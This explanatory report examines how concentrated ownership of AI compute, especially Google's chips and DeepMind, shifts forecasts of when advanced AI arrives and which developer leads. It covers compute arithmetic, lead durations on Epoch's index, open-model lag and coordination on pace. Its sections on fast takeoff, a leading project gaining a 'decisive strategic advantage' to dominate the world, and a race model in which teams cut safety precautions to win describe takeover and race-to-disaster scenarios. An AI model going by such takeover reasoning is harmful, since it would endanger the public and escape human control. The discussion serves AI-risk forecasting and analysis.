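The date advanced AI arrives depends on the first developer to build it. Giving DeepMind more compute would bring that date forward by eight months only if DeepMind were already likely to be first. If OpenAI were likely to be first, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a DeepMind with 4 million would have 2.3 times as much compute. That would bring the date forward by about seven months if DeepMind used its chips as well as OpenAI does. Google has led Epoch's index only twice, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

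To pool all of its compute, Google would also have to take chips from its cloud customers and from the products that pay for its research. Those customers include Anthropic, another frontier developer, so pooling would speed up Google's AI development but slow down Anthropic's.

Lost revenue could eventually cancel the gain. Suppose that pooling immediately gives DeepMind 2.5 times as much compute, but Google's lower income cuts the growth of that compute from fourfold a year to threefold. After ln(2.5)/ln(4/3) ≈ 3.2 years, DeepMind would have the same compute as it would have had without pooling, and after that it would have less. Pooling would therefore bring advanced AI forward if it were otherwise expected in 2028, but could delay it if it were expected in the 2030s.

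For the same reason, moving chips and staff to products does not simply delay general AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for the compute to make AI better still. Product work contributes to this loop as long as customers will pay for general models. It is more likely to delay general AI when the product is narrow, such as the smart cars the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

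Any lab can make a similar trade without changing owners. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to running its models for users. If OpenAI cut off its users, it could immediately double its research compute. By the rule of thumb, that would gain it up to six months, nearly as much as DeepMind would gain from Google's entire fleet. OpenAI would also lose most of its income.

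The formula breaks down if AI takes over AI research completely. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has modelled this case with compute held constant. Better software does more research, which produces better software. If compute does not grow, *g* is 1 and ln(*g*) is 0, so the formula gives an infinite gain. A better approximation is that extra compute speeds up experiments. If doubling compute doubled the speed of research, a process that would have taken a year would take six months, and one that would have taken two months would take one. The time saved is a proportion of the time remaining, so it is small if the process is fast.

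### When the headroom runs out

Frontier developers have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because other users still have most of the world's compute. Epoch AI uses "headroom" to mean the compute these developers could still take over. In its projection of two labs whose compute grows a third faster than the world's total, their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years, and after that their growth depends on how fast the world can make chips. Concentration therefore speeds up the leaders for a few years, until they run out of headroom.

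The labs' combined share of compute rises fourfold in this projection. If the world's compute triples each year, this one-time gain equals ln(4)/ln(3) years of growth in world compute, or about 15 months. A forecaster who extends the labs' current fourfold annual growth from the end of 2025 to the end of 2033 would miss the slowdown that comes when their share stops rising. If it stopped at 80%, the labs would reach the predicted amount of compute about ten months late.

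To keep growing four times a year after that, the labs would need the world's AI spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without such growth in spending, it still expects progress to continue, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. For example, if the world's compute had been tripling every year and spending then stayed flat, with each dollar buying 30% more computation every year, the stock of compute would still grow by nearly 90% in the first year and 60% in the second.

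Epoch notes that headroom would run out sooner than projected if the top four or five developers all expanded at this rate. But it may also shrink more slowly, because long contracts already commit much of the world's compute to other users, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, making further increases in share more expensive.

Ownership could matter more in such a slowdown than it does now. If compute grows 1.6 times a year, doubling a lab's share gives it as much extra compute as about a year and a half of growth. Independent labs would find it hard to rent more chips, while Google could still move its own from customers to DeepMind as contracts ended. Ownership therefore affects the expected date of advanced AI more in forecasts that put it in the mid-2030s or later, by which time the headroom may be gone.

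### What surveys ask

Surveys of experts generally ask when machines will have some ability, regardless of who builds them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Neither definition mentions ownership, and neither do the questions about general AI on the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The survey answers also changed a great deal depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability. AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting general AI.

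The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer. Participants predicted how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's assumptions about willingness to spend. The question covers the size of the budget, but not whether a conglomerate, an independent lab or a government would provide it.

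Some survey respondents probably considered concentration when estimating when advanced AI will arrive, but a single date doesn't show how much it affected their estimate. A survey could measure the effect by asking for two dates, one assuming that a single developer will control half the world's AI compute by 2030 and one assuming that no developer will have more than a tenth.

### Whether robots count

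The large companies' robotics holdings matter directly to a forecast only if its definition of advanced AI includes physical work. Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both define their main milestones by cognitive tasks, so owning a robot maker would affect when those milestones are reached only if experience with robots made general models more capable. So far the benefit has mostly gone the other way, with general models improving the robots.

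Cotra's definition is less clear-cut. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles in 25 years would double in two and a half. Factories, mines and building sites probably could not keep up unless machines did much of the physical work. Yet her model has no input for robots, because it estimates when a project could afford to train the software. Epoch AI's guide suggests that she would probably have used the same biological comparisons even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently, so her 2052 estimate is better read as a date for the software than for the growth.

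Other definitions explicitly include physical work. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, while a separate question about "weakly general" AI has no physical test. A developer with good robots and plenty of recordings could bring forward the date of the first milestone without affecting the second. The 2023 survey can't be used to estimate how much time physical work adds, because "every task" and "every occupation" both include it. The 69-year gap between the two medians must therefore come mostly from the wording.

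If a definition requires robots to be doing the work already, factory capacity becomes the main constraint. Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, they would take about thirteen years to reach 100 million annually, and a manufacturer that started with twice the capacity would save one year, by the same formula with *g* = 2. The relevant capacity belongs to companies such as AgiBot, Unitree, Hyundai and Tesla. Advanced software might shorten the wait by designing and running better factories. AI Futures Project does not model this, but Lifland thought a year might be long enough for automated production to make a substantial difference. Partly for that reason, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff.

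## Does concentration change who is expected to lead, and by how much?

Google could gain seven or eight months by giving DeepMind all its chips. The leading developers have recently been closer together than that, so the gain matters a great deal when forecasting who will develop advanced AI first. It hardly affects a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive if the range covers decades. The importance of a lead also depends on whether it grows or shrinks as AI improves, which people were debating before Google bought DeepMind.

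### One project or many

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the right design first and pull far ahead within weeks or even hours, before anyone else could respond. He thought trade would not help the other projects much, because AI programs with different designs can't easily use each other's parts.

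Hanson expected AI to grow as economies do, through many small improvements in different places. A firm invents only a small part of what it uses, and buys, licenses or copies the rest. He agreed that AI programs have trouble sharing what they learn, but drew the opposite conclusion, that groups of AIs that overcame this would beat isolated ones. He expected the first such groups to be emulations of human brains, which would share a design. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, agreed with Hanson and expected any superintelligence to arrive gradually, without a dramatic advantage for whoever came first.

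Owning many capabilities gives a conglomerate little advantage on either view. If Hanson is right, any company can buy the parts it lacks. If Yudkowsky is right, the winner needs one good design and enough computers, and a robot factory adds very little. Common ownership gives a large advantage only when the parts are worth much more together and are hard to buy separately. Waymo's private driving recordings and DeepMind's world models may be such a case. Google's robotics work is a weaker case, since Google gets most of what it needs from partners.

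Events since 2008 have not clearly favoured either man. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand. General learning methods with a lot of computation did far better, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful designs would suggest. But Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning became general faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. And several companies have stayed close to the frontier by using published designs and each other's ideas, much as Hanson expected.

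This record cannot settle the dispute, which is about what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reports in *Locality of AI Transition* that it had seen no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a sudden large jump. Such jumps are very rare, which favours Hanson's view, though AI Impacts acknowledges that the subject is controversial.

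### When a lead becomes decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a lead would give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins, but if the lead is shorter, the two takeoffs overlap and the second project may be able to compete.

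If the leading project had a four-month lead and its takeoff lasted three weeks, it would finish more than three months before the runner-up began its own. If the takeoff lasted three years, the leader would still have 32 months to go when the runner-up began. Bostrom noted that rivals in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the first American satellite reached orbit about four months after Sputnik.

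The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not use that lead to take over the world. A forecast of dominance therefore needs assumptions about both how far ahead the leader would be and what it would do with its lead.

Idle servers and unpublished research could lengthen a conglomerate's lead during a takeoff. If the company also owned factories and robots, it could turn better software into physical power sooner. These holdings would matter most in a takeoff of months or years, since a takeoff of days would leave little time to build anything.

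### The race model

Having rivals close behind can also affect how careful the leader is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple mathematical model of this in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

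A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only when

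*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The chance would be 80% if the lead were only 0.1, and zero if the lead were 0.5 or more.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because its own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals.

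The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the overall risk, with enmity set to 0.5. When µ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When µ is 5, the gain from capability is five times the gain from dropping precautions.

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
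|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one seldom wins.

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores for most new models, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

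Reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk in that row, but whether a particular merger helps depends on who merges. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, again with an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.7, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 20%. If the second and third merge and keep a capability of 0.6, the chance stays at 80%. By this reasoning, a conglomerate might make the race safer by buying its closest rival, but not by buying a minor start-up.

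The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, a team with a large enough advantage can choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety precautions slow a team down. If customers prefer reliable models, or if a careless developer loses months to an accident, precautions may help a team win. *Superintelligence 28*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that the book's version of the model seems to treat precautions only as a drawback. In that case, no team would take any, even without competition. The version above avoids this because the winner benefits from its own precautions.

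The model also fixes the number of teams, although Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. A takeover that removes one competitor and causes another to form may leave the number unchanged. Capability in the model is random, so a conglomerate cannot gain a lead by buying more chips. The percentages in the table illustrate how the incentives work and should not be used in a forecast.

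### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was o1's, at 98 days. Epoch AI put the median at about seven weeks for the 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026.

Only nine of the 17 changes in Epoch's September table passed the lead from one company to another. Often, one OpenAI model took the lead from another. OpenAI led for seven months, from mid-April to 18 November 2025, with four successive models. The seven-week median is therefore a poor estimate of how long a company stays ahead.

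Epoch also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the margin of error. Counting only statistically clear changes would lengthen some of the leads.

Another way to measure a lead is to find when the best available model first passed a developer's best score. The table does this for 16 June 2026, using scores from Epoch's data.

| Developer | Best score | When a higher score first appeared | Months behind |
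|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | — | Leader |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 23 April 2026 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai (open weights) | 152.7 | 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| SpaceX's xAI | 148.9 | 7 August 2025 or earlier | At least 10 |

The order of the top two is uncertain because their scores differ by far less than the margin of error. Google's place is also less certain than it looks. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in data from a few weeks earlier. With that score, Google would have led for two weeks in February and March and been about three and a half months behind in June. Google was also between flagship models at the time, so part of its lag was due to release dates.

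### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how long a developer's lead over everyone else lasts. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026, they were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

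This test is generous to open models. If their estimated score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The average score gap of 8 points also implies a lag of just over six months, because frontier scores have risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024.

The choice of index affects the measured gap about as much as the choice of test. The scores in the table above put the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about seven months behind when it came out in June. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

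The gap between open and closed models may be larger than any of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The leading closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when the average lag was three months.

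National leads are of similar size. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Chinese companies together own much less compute than Google, yet they can reach the capabilities of American companies within about a year, so large chip holdings have so far given the leaders a head start of months.

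### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI progress sped up. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every *d* months. A developer that is *L* months behind can then complete tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a company four months behind the leader will have a model that can handle eight-hour tasks when the leader's can handle tasks that take a person sixteen hours. This lead is commercially useful but far too small to let one company dominate the rest.

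| Doubling time | 7 weeks behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 3 | 16 | 128 |

The factor grows because the leader speeds up first. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to cut the leader's doubling time from four months to one. Over the next four months, the leader's task length doubles four times while the follower's doubles once, so the factor rises from 2 to 16. The follower then reaches the level at which the leader sped up and speeds up too, after which the factor stays at 16.

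This calculation assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind. It probably would if catching up depended on hiring people or building data centres, which take about as long however fast the software improves. But if the follower could use the leader's products in its own research, or download an open model nearly as good, its lag might shrink along with the doubling time. If both shrank by the same proportion, the factor would stay at two. Yudkowsky's view fits the first case and Hanson's fits the second, so the calculation expresses their disagreement in numbers but doesn't resolve it.

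### The odds for each company

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can be a weak guide to who will lead in AI, because the event being bet on may be narrower than it sounds. A price of 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60%, but only for the exact event that settles the bet. In 2025, for example, the betting site Polymarket ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model. It settled them using a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. A company can win such a bet by producing answers that people like, even if its model isn't the best at AI research. Each market also covered a single date only weeks away, so even a high price gives little information about who will build advanced AI.

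The record on Epoch's index is a rough starting point for forecasting who will lead. From GPT-4's release to the start of September 2026, OpenAI led on about four days in five, Anthropic on about one in six, and Google on only 3%. A forecaster shouldn't use these shares as odds without adjusting them, because they include GPT-4's unusually long lead and Anthropic had become much stronger by the end of the period. Still, a forecast that makes Google the favourite has to assume that Google will do much better than it did over this period.

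The best reason for that optimism is Google's reserve of chips. By the rule of thumb for converting compute into time, giving DeepMind the whole reserve would gain it four and a half to eight months. Google was about four months behind in June 2026, so the reserve could have brought it level with the leader or put it up to four months ahead, if DeepMind had used the chips as well as its rivals use theirs. The lead over Anthropic could have been wider, because Anthropic rents some of those chips and would have lost them.

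Concentrated ownership matters more to who leads than to when advanced AI arrives. Google's chances of leading should rise if it starts moving compute from its cloud customers to DeepMind, or if rented chips become scarce. Google's ownership of chips it rents to Anthropic is a much stronger reason to expect good profits than to expect Google to lead.

Amazon and Microsoft also own large reserves of chips, but neither has led Epoch's index with its own model. Chips are worth less to a company that still has to build a team to use them.

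### Agreement and power

A small number of developers could find it easier to agree on how fast to develop AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that this was needed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Even among a few companies, one company's refusal to slow down can pressure the others to continue.

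Agreement is even harder with more companies. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five companies and 35% with ten. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

The open-weight lag limits how long the leaders could pause on their own. If they stopped for six months and open-weight developers continued at the same pace, the open models would catch up or come close. The followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' models and papers. But a pause of several years would need either the followers' agreement or some control over their chips. Chip ownership is concentrated enough to make such control imaginable. The five largest owners could write limits on training into their rental contracts, including those with labs that had not agreed to slow down.

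An agreement on pace also needs a way to check that companies are keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects, all of which tend to reveal how capable each team is. In their model, knowing each other's capabilities can increase the risk, but secrecy makes trust harder to build. A promise that outsiders can check is probably worth revealing this information, because a company has less reason to race if it knows its rivals are keeping to a limit.

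The case against fewer developers is that the remaining companies would hold more power. The race model leaves this out because it counts a safe AI as a complete success regardless of who owns it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists concentrated power among the systemic risks of AI, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly. Its worst cases include a permanent totalitarian regime. It also says that races between developers make every other risk worse, so it gives reasons to worry about having many developers as well as few.

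The remaining developers would not necessarily be careful, either. Grey and Segerie cite a summer 2025 safety index in which no company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks, those from which humanity could never recover. A leader that does not know how to make its AI safe gains little from extra time unless it uses that time to learn how.

Marciniak describes a less dramatic form of power, which he calls private governance. A company that controls an important service can use its contracts and technical rules to decide what research to permit, what content to accept and whose accounts to close. He considers the danger greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal them. A choice of several models may not help much if they all run on the same company's cloud. OpenAI's decision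 to withdraw its models from Cursor shows how a supplier can change a customer's business. Cursor could still turn to other developers, but it would have had fewer alternatives with two left instead of five.

Dispersed ownership would not necessarily protect ordinary people either. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, an essay on the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, argues that people could fare badly even if Hanson is right and no project takes over, because keeping humans alive would become a less profitable use of resources as AI became more productive. Hanson replies that people could live well by owning part of the new economy, as long as the law protected their property. The essay questions how long that protection would last, noting that farming societies took land from nomadic ones by force.

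The most practical difference between an industry with few AI developers and one with many is how easily outsiders can check a company's claims. When there are many developers, competitors test each other's claims, and researchers who lose access to one company's models can study another's. University researchers often cannot afford the compute to reproduce a frontier result, so many depend on cloud credits from the companies whose claims they would be checking. If fewer companies build advanced AI, outside evaluators will need computers and funding that those companies cannot take away.
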